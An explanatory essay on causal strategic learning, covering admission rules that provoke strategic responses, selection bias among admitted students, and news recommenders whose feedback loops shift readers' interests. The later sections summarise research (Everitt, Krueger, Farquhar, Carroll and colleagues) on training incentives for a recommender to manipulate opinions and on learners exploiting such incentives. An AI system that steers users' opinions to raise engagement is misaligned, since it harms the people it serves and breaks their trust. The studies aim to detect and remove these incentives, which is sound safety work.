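A college might want an admission rule that helps students do better, predicts how they will do, or has weights equal to the true causal effects. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) shows that these aims can require different rules when some causes are hidden.

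The paper's example is a car insurer that records whether customers own a car, drive a minivan and have a motorcycle licence, but not how carefully they drive. Only careful driving and the licence reduce accident costs directly, each by one unit. The table shows what happens if the insurer rewards one feature with a weight of 1.

| Feature rewarded | True effect of the feature | How customers respond | Total improvement |
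|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | 0 | Buy a new car and drive more carefully to protect it | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | 0 | No response in the example | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | +1 | Learn to ride and become more reckless | −1 |

Rewarding car ownership is best for safety, though owning a car has no effect in itself. Owning a minivan helps with prediction because many minivan drivers are cautious parents. A rule that used the true effects would reward motorcycle licences and make customers less safe.

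Shavit and colleagues split prediction error into the error on people's original features and the error in predicting how their responses to the model change the outcome. Using a feature like minivan ownership reduces the first error but may increase the second if people can easily change that feature.

The insurer can find the rule that most improves outcomes by first rewarding nothing, then rewarding one feature at a time and measuring the average change in accident costs. It doesn't need to know which hidden features exist or how customers change them. In the example, it would measure +2, 0 and −1, so the best rule of a given size rewards owning a car and penalises a licence half as much. The insurer can also test each feature on a separate group of customers at the same time.

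This also explains how the instrument fails when hidden features can change. The method from Harris and colleagues would estimate that car ownership and licences have effects of 2 and −1, when their true effects are 0 and 1. The estimates do correctly predict what happens when the insurer rewards a car or a licence, and that may be what matters to an organisation that only wants better outcomes.

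Shavit and colleagues write that when every feature is visible, the true coefficients satisfy all three aims. This is right for prediction and for estimating the coefficients, but by their own formula it is wrong for improving outcomes. Suppose two visible features each have a true effect of 1, and a unit of effort raises the first by 2 or the second by 1. Among rules whose squared weights add up to 1, equal weights improve the outcome by 3.54, but weights of 0.97 and 0.24 improve it by 4.12. A college that wants to improve outcomes would therefore put more weight on what students can easily improve. In this model, the true coefficients still guarantee that people's responses never make the average outcome worse.

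Fairness may be another reason to use the true effects. In the model from Harris and colleagues, suppose two students have the same grades and the same ability to improve them, but only one can afford test coaching. If the rule gives test scores a weight of 0.5 and coaching raises that student's score by 2, the coached student's predicted GPA is one point higher, although both students will do equally well. A rule based on the true effects avoids this. But the definition of fairness compares students only on causal features and their ability to change them, so a rule can count as fair even if a poor background has already lowered someone's grades.

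All of these methods take time. Shavit and colleagues, whose paper is purely theoretical, warn that testing rules makes predictions much less accurate in the short term, and recommend it mainly where outcomes can be observed quickly. A college would have to announce a rule before students earned their high-school grades, then wait at least a year after admission for their college GPAs.

### Only admitted students have a GPA

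Colleges never see how rejected applicants would have done. Suppose ability and grades are unrelated among 100 applicants, with 25 in each combination of high or low ability and high or low grades. The college admits anyone with high grades or an impressive interview, and the applicants who interview well are exactly those with high ability. It admits 50 applicants with high grades, half of whom have high ability, and 25 with low grades, all of whom have high ability. Admission is a collider, like the bank's approval of anyone with a high income or a guarantor. Grades and ability are therefore negatively correlated among admitted students, which makes good grades look like a worse sign of ability than they are.

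The instrument can fail even if the college decides only on recorded grades, without interviews. In the example with two rules, suppose the college admits everyone with grades of at least 2.6. Under the first rule, it admits only well-off applicants, whose average grades are 3.2 and average GPA is 3.0. Under the second rule, less well-off applicants also reach the bar. Average grades among admitted students are still 3.2, but average GPA falls to 2.6. The second rule seems to lower GPA, although it raised every applicant's GPA by 0.2.

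*Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2023) explains this by adding a node W for admission, with arrows into it from the features and the rule. W is a descendant of X′, which is a collider on the path M → A → X′ ← U → Y′. Conditioning on W opens this path, so among admitted applicants the rule is no longer independent of their background.

They solve this by comparing rules that admit the same kinds of people. If the college admits the top half of applicants instead of using a fixed bar, it admits the well-off group under both rules. That group's grades rise from 3.2 to 3.6 and its GPA from 3.0 to 3.2, which gives the correct effect of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

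Vo and colleagues prove a general version for colleges that rank applicants. The second rule must multiply every weight in the first by the same positive number, for example changing weights of 1 and 2 to 2 and 4. Everyone's features then shift in the same direction and by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. The background of admitted students stays the same on average, and

change in average GPA = Σ (change in the average of a feature × its effect),

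where the sum is over the recorded features and both averages cover admitted students only. Each pair of rules gives one equation, so two features need at least two pairs with different relative weights.

The proof requires all applicants to gain equally from the same effort, an assumption Harris and colleagues didn't need. If some applicants gain more, doubling the weights moves them up the ranking, and the mix of admitted students changes again.

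A more basic difficulty is the model's assumption that applicants try to raise their predicted GPA. Under that assumption, doubling every weight makes them work harder. But the doubling doesn't change anyone's rank, so applicants who care only about getting in would have no reason to respond, and the college would learn nothing. The college could give them an incentive by attaching scholarships to the score, but scholarships might affect GPA directly, which would invalidate the instrument in another way.

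### Choosing good students or motivating them

Limited places also give the college a new conflict of aims. It cares about the GPA of the students it admits, which depends on how good they would have been anyway and how much the rule led them to improve. Under some simplifying assumptions, Vo and colleagues show that the best weights are proportional to

α + γΩθ\*.

α describes how much each weight helps to select strong students, γ is how much applicants care about their score, θ\* is the true effects of the features, and Ω describes how rewarding a feature changes the features.

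For example, suppose α is 0.6 for test scores and 0.2 for grades, because tests reveal ability well, and only grades improve GPA, so the second term is 0 for test scores and 0.5 for grades. The best weights are then in the ratio 0.6 to 0.7. The college gives test scores nearly as much weight as grades, and applicants spend time on test preparation that doesn't help them at college.

In the worst case, the rule that selects the best students encourages applicants to become worse students. Vo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could forbid rules whose incentives lower the outcomes of admitted students. A college would need an estimate of Ωθ\* to comply, so Vo and colleagues want to recover causal effects despite selection.

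They also argue that using the college's best rule instead of the true effects can unjustly reduce an applicant's chance of admission, and they bound the probability of a large reduction. But in this result the chance of admission depends on the applicant's own score, so everyone's chance can rise together. With a fixed number of places, lowering one person's chance raises someone else's.

Competition between colleges makes the estimation harder. Applicants respond to all the rules at once, and whether they enrol at one college depends on which others admit them. A college that doubles its own weights can't keep its student body the same if its rivals are changing their rules too. Vo and colleagues therefore propose that all the colleges scale their rules in the same two rounds, each by any positive number. The proof also assumes that applicants admitted by the same set of colleges are equally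 likely to choose each one, whatever their background. In practice, a student from a poor family may be more likely to choose the cheaper college.

### Simulated students and real responses

Harris and colleagues based their simulation on records of 1,000 real students. They set the effect on college GPA to 0.5 for high-school grades and to zero for scores on the SAT, a standard US admission test. Disadvantaged students started with lower grades and scores, found it harder to raise them, and had lower college GPAs for other reasons too. Over 5,000 rounds, the ordinary regression estimate stayed at about 0.05 GPA points per 100 extra SAT points, while the instrumental-variable estimate converged to the true effect of zero.

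The simulated college had two advantages over a real one: it saw every applicant's GPA, and it varied its rule widely. The weight on SAT scores varied so much that the rule penalised higher scores in more than a third of rounds. Harris and colleagues say that a college could make slight changes to a reasonable rule instead, but their experiment doesn't show how long that approach would take.

Vo and colleagues used a similar simulation in which the college admitted the top half of applicants and saw outcomes only for those it admitted. Estimates from ordinary regression and the original instrument stayed biased, while those from their own method approached the true effects. With several colleges, the method worked when they all scaled their rules together. In a test with three colleges, the third got much more accurate estimates by joining the other two, which also benefited.

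The conflict between selecting and motivating students was small in these simulations. The college's best rule gave admitted students an average GPA of 2.530, compared with 2.511 for a rule based on the true effects. With two colleges, the difference was about 0.02, less than the standard error of either average.

There is much less field evidence on which features people change when a rule changes. Podimata mentions applicants who retake tests, take preparation courses or even switch schools to get a better class rank. Harris and colleagues cite an average gain of 46 points when students retake the SAT. In their simulation, disadvantaged students gained about 36 points and advantaged students about 91, which is roughly realistic for what students can achieve. But the 46-point gain comes from retaking a test, so it doesn't show how strongly students would respond to a change in an admission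 rule.

The closest field experiment is the Kenyan one by Björkegren and colleagues. Their app imitated phone-based lenders, to which 27% of Kenyan adults owed money at the time. The app paid people to change single behaviours, which resembles the one-feature-at-a-time tests that Shavit and colleagues recommend. Measuring how phone use responded corresponds to the first step of the instrument. The second step would have been uninformative because phone use doesn't affect income.

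The experiment suggests that a college should publish its rule if it wants to learn from the responses. Most of the changes in behaviour under a hidden rule weren't in the direction the rule rewarded, so a secret rule is a weak instrument, though it may be harder to game. No college seems to have randomised its published admission rule and followed the applicants through to graduation.

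## News recommenders: clicks, opinions and who stays

A news recommender chooses which articles each reader sees. Its choices can affect what readers click on, what they think, and whether they keep using the service. The service records clicks and departures, but not opinions. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) groups such effects by the part of the system that a decision changes. Its five kinds of feedback loop cover all the examples the team found in 24 papers on automated decisions.

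### Five loops as arrows

Pagan and colleagues draw the system as a block diagram, with processes as blocks and the quantities that pass between them as arrows. A reader joins from the wider population, has certain interests, builds up a click history, and clicks on some of the articles they see. The service uses the history to predict clicks and decide what to show. A feedback loop runs from this decision back to one of the blocks.

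A causal graph represents quantities as nodes and processes as arrows, so a loop into a block becomes an arrow from the articles shown to that block's output. The graph needs a copy of each variable for each round, so that today's articles can affect tomorrow's opinions. The deployment node M points to the articles shown.

| Loop | Arrow in the causal graph |
|---|---|
| Sampling | articles → who keeps using the service |
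| Individual | articles → readers' opinions and interests |
| Feature | articles → recorded click history |
| Outcome | articles → clicks, with opinions unchanged |
| Model | articles → which clicks enter the training data |

Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial if people react strategically to get better decisions. They class gaming as an adversarial feature loop and improvement as an adversarial individual loop. Users can also act together, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) proposes ways for listeners on music platforms to coordinate so that the recommender promotes emerging artists.

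The causal graph shows what each loop leaves unchanged. If articles affect only the click history, opinions aren't descendants of M, so deployment can't change them. If articles do change opinions, the chance that a reader with given opinions clicks on a given article can stay the same, because the opinions and the article together block the path from M to the click.

The service can't use that relation, because it doesn't record opinions. If it keeps only the share of recommended articles that each reader clicked, the path M → past articles → opinions → click is open, so the relation between history and clicks can change. A complete record of the articles each reader saw would block this path.

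Like a lender's records, the service's data are selective, because they cover only people who stay and often only clicks on articles it chose to show. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, distinguish a model's effect on a sample, such as an app's existing users, from its effect on all potential users. In their worst case, the model's predictions turn out right in the sample but wrong in the population.

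### One recommender, five simulations

Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item, such as a video. Each user's interest in the item is a number between 0 and 1, which in most of the simulations averages 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. The platform predicts interest from past clicks, recommends the item if the prediction exceeds 0.5, and retrains after every round. Each simulation includes one feedback loop.

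| Loop | Assumed effect of the recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Users who don't get it leave, and the larger group supplies more of the replacements | Group 2 shrinks from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | Interest rises in users who get it and falls in the others | Interest becomes very high in group 1 and very low in group 2 |
| Feature | Click histories become more accurate | An initial underestimate of group 2's interest disappears |
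| Model | The platform learns only from users who get it | Predictions become accurate quickly for group 1 and much later for group 2 |
| Outcome | The chance of a click rises by 0.2 with it and falls by 0.2 without it | Predictions end up about 0.2 above group 1's interest and 0.2 below group 2's |

The feature loop helps here because the new information is accurate. In that simulation, both groups have an average interest of 0.5. The simulations assume all of these effects, so they show what each arrow would lead to if it existed, but not whether it exists in real recommenders.

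The individual and outcome loops would be hard to tell apart on a real platform. In both loops, group 1 clicks more and group 2 clicks less, but only the individual loop changes anyone's interest.

### Why clicks don't reveal opinions

Suppose a service shows an article on a political cause to 1,000 readers. The 200 who support the cause click on it, and nobody else does. After the service deploys a new recommender, 30% of its readers click on similar articles. At least three histories fit this change:

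- Another 100 readers came to support the cause.
- Nobody's opinion changed, but the recommender moved these articles to the top of the page, where 100 of the other readers clicked out of curiosity.
- Nobody's opinion or clicking habits changed, but 333 of the other readers left, so the 200 supporters are now 30% of the 667 who remain.

The service can check its user list to see who has left. It can't distinguish a change in opinion from the effect of placement using click rates alone, because either one gives 300 clicks from 1,000 readers.

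An experiment could separate the two. If the service moves the articles back down the page for a random half of its readers and their click rate immediately returns to 20%, placement probably caused the rise. A lasting rise is harder to interpret, since readers may have changed their minds or just got used to clicking on such articles. The service could also ask readers what they think.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues try to infer preferences from clicks. They fit a model to complete histories of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how the same users would respond to a new recommender. This can work if past recommenders varied enough that the data include histories similar to those the new one would produce.

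Forecasting clicks this way doesn't require knowing why people click. To infer preferences as well, Carroll and colleagues assume a known rule for how preferences determine choices. If that rule left out placement, the method would count the 100 curious readers as new supporters of the cause.

### What the training objective rewards

A recommender can change opinions without its training rewarding it for doing so. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, separate the two with causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs in which some nodes are decisions and others are utilities, the quantities that the system's training maximises. For the recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks:

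posts → opinions → clicks and posts → clicks

The descendant rule shows what a decision can affect. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility. A reader's opinions after seeing the posts are on such a path. The reader's original opinions also affect clicks, but no path leads from the posts to them, so there is no incentive to control them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition for counting things a system can't bring about.

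Under the formal definition, expected utility must change if the variable responds as though the system had made a different decision while everything else stays the same. This must hold for every optimal policy. In an invented example, a recommender shows one of two posts today, and its utility is the expected number of clicks over two days.

| Post shown today | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Total |
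|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Rousing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The rousing post gets fewer clicks today but strengthens the reader's views, which makes the reader more likely to click tomorrow. The best policy is therefore to show it. If the reader's opinions had instead developed as they would after the calm post, the total would be 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 rather than 1.2, so there is an incentive to control opinions.

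Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the reader's original opinions. The rousing post then scores 0.9 and the calm one 1.0, so the system shows the calm one. The separate model must describe the original reader. If developers fit it to people whose opinions earlier posts have changed, its predictions will include the effect of those changes, which the reward is meant to exclude. One remedy is to train the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the service offered only that post.

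As with d-separation, a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs can't be used to compare the strength of incentives, and that designers must know the causal relations. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under a formal definition of intention, a system can intentionally bring about an outcome only if the same kind of path exists. Under either result, a system without such a path can still change a variable as a side effect.

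### Incentives that a training method can reveal

Training doesn't always find the best policy, so an incentive in the graph may have no effect on a system's behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study when such incentives do affect behaviour. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. An incentive to cause such a shift exists if the shift would improve performance. They call the incentive hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to exploit it more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed otherwise.

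They tested this in a simple game where a learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The researchers wanted a learner that considers only the current reward, and so defects. Ordinary learners almost always defected.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the reward function had not changed. One reason is that selection can happen after several rounds, when earlier cooperation has raised the learners' rewards. But cooperation also appeared when selection happened every round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to have a high reward at selection.

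Even without this selection step, Q-learning, a standard method, failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Setting a system to ignore future rewards is therefore not always enough to make it short-sighted.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article to one type of user makes those users more interested in its topic, which is concept shift. It also causes covariate shift, because those users become more or less likely to return depending on how much the topic interests them. The researchers trained twenty recommenders to predict clicks, with and without population-based training every ten steps.

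Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but the user base and users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the platform. More accurate recommenders might cause more change anyway, so the researchers also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. In that comparison, population-based training caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

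The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any change one learner causes benefits another learner instead. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

### Training that ignores the path through opinions

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the incentive directly. They call part of the world delicate if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, and give political beliefs as a possible example. Their objective for an action a is

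the reward from a, with the delicate variables set to the values they would have had under a default action.

This keeps the path posts → clicks and removes posts → opinions → clicks. In the two-day example, with the calm post as the default, the rousing post again scores 0.9. The suggestion from Everitt and colleagues is a special case that holds opinions at their original values. Designers can instead simulate how opinions would develop under a recommender they trust, or assume a rule for how opinions change naturally.

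Farquhar and colleagues tried all three versions in the toy news recommender, treating users' interests as delicate. Each version slowed the change in interests with little loss of accuracy. Context swapping slowed it at first but led to more change later, partly because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

None of the three versions stopped interests from changing. In this simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their interests. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows people the same topics repeatedly. In the two-day example, the new objective can also fail to prevent change. If the rousing post gets 0.6 clicks today instead of 0.4, it scores 1.1 under the new objective and beats the calm post. The system then shows it for today's clicks, and the reader's views still change.

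Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if the delicate variables are stable, meaning actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable because people already face many competing influences, but consider stability hard to prove.

Estimating the objective is also difficult. If a rousing post makes someone visit more often, they click more, which the objective should count. They also see more posts that change their opinions, and the objective should ignore that effect. The designer therefore needs to know how often a frequent visitor would click if they had the opinions of an infrequent one. No experiment on real readers can create this combination, because each reader visits either often or rarely. A simulation can, but only if its model of readers is right.

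The designer must also at least partly measure users' opinions and decide which variables are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues consider it acceptable to build loyalty through good service, so they left in place the recommender's incentive to influence which users stay. Someone worried about compulsive use might disagree.

Carroll and colleagues prefer to judge preference changes directly, since recommenders can shift preferences in undesirable ways even without an incentive to do so. They define some changes as safe, such as those that would occur with random recommendations. They measure how much less a user would value the items that user chose if the user's preferences had changed only in the safe way. In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse than a short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for unsafe changes.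 The method can penalise harmless changes, because any list of safe changes is likely to be incomplete.

### Experiments with real users

Studies of real platforms test different arrows in the causal graph, which partly explains why their results seem to conflict. One question is whether recommenders or readers' own preferences determine what people see. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports a finding by Manoel Ribeiro and co-authors that someone who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than users typically do. This finding concerns the arrow from the recommender to the videos people see, and doesn't show how those videos affect their opinions.

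Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the arrow from recommendations to opinions in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube, and found that more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. But participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The toy recommenders changed interests over hundreds of steps, so these experiments are weak evidence about slow effects.

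The strongest evidence that a deployed feed can change opinions comes from an experiment on the platform X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The experiment tests the total effect of M on several variables at once. The table compares users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with those who stayed on the chronological feed.

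| Variable | Effect of switching the algorithm on |
|---|---|
| Use of X | 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back |
| Accounts followed | 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account |
| Views on policy and current events | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No significant effect |

The researchers measured views with a survey, so the result doesn't depend on interpreting clicks. The change in views is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21, and seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

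The algorithm could have changed views as a side effect of showing engaging posts. Compared with posts in the chronological feed, those in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, and more of them were conservative (17.1% versus 14.6%). The experiment tested the feed's effect on opinions but not the path from opinions to the training objective, so it doesn't show whether X's training rewarded changes in opinion.

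Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. This matches a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which also replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found no detectable change in political attitudes. It might seem to follow that these feeds don't affect opinions, but Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation:

algorithmic feed → accounts followed → later chronological feed → opinions

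People who follow an account because of the algorithm keep seeing its posts after they switch the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues examined the chronological feeds of a smaller sample of users after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithmic feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one.

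The difference between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off could also arise because users had chosen their original feeds, and those who chose the chronological one may react differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the difference, but unmeasured characteristics such as personality could still explain it.

Gauthier and colleagues also describe a more direct test of the effect of content. In that experiment, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's algorithmic feed, and this did affect hostility between parties. X's own algorithm may not have changed the mix of posts in the same way or by as much.

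If followed accounts do carry the effect, D(θ) can't fully describe a news feed, because the data depend on past models as well as the current one. Rodemann and colleagues use a more general map that takes both the previous distribution and the new model as inputs. In the causal graph, setting M to 0 after years of use then has a different effect from never having deployed the model, so a service can't learn what its readers would have thought without the recommender by briefly turning it off.
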